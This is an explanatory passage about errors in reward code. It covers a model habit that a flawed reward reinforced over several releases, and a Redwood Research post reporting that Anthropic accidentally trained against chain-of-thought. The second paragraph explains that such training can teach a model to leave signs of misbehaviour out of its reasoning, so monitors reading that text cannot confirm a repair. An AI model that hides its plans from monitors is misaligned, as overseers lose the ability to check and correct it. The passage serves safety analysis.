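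Restoring an older model would have been a poor solution here. The habit was mostly harmless and had built up over several releases, so a version from before it would have lacked months of other improvements. The case would be far more serious if the reward had favoured something harmful and equally hard to notice. About four months passed between the first clear sign and the discovery of the cause, and even then the investigators were lucky that the habit involved a word they could search for.

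Some errors in reward code leave no such trace. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, concerns rewards that mistakenly took account of a model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working through a problem. Such training can teach a model to leave signs of misbehaviour out of that text. Redwood Research points out that Anthropic's risk report relied little on being able to monitor this reasoning, and it doesn't regard the incidents as typical of the company's safety work. A team repairing such a model couldn't confirm the repair by reading its reasoning, because a model that hides its plans may write the same text as one that has none.
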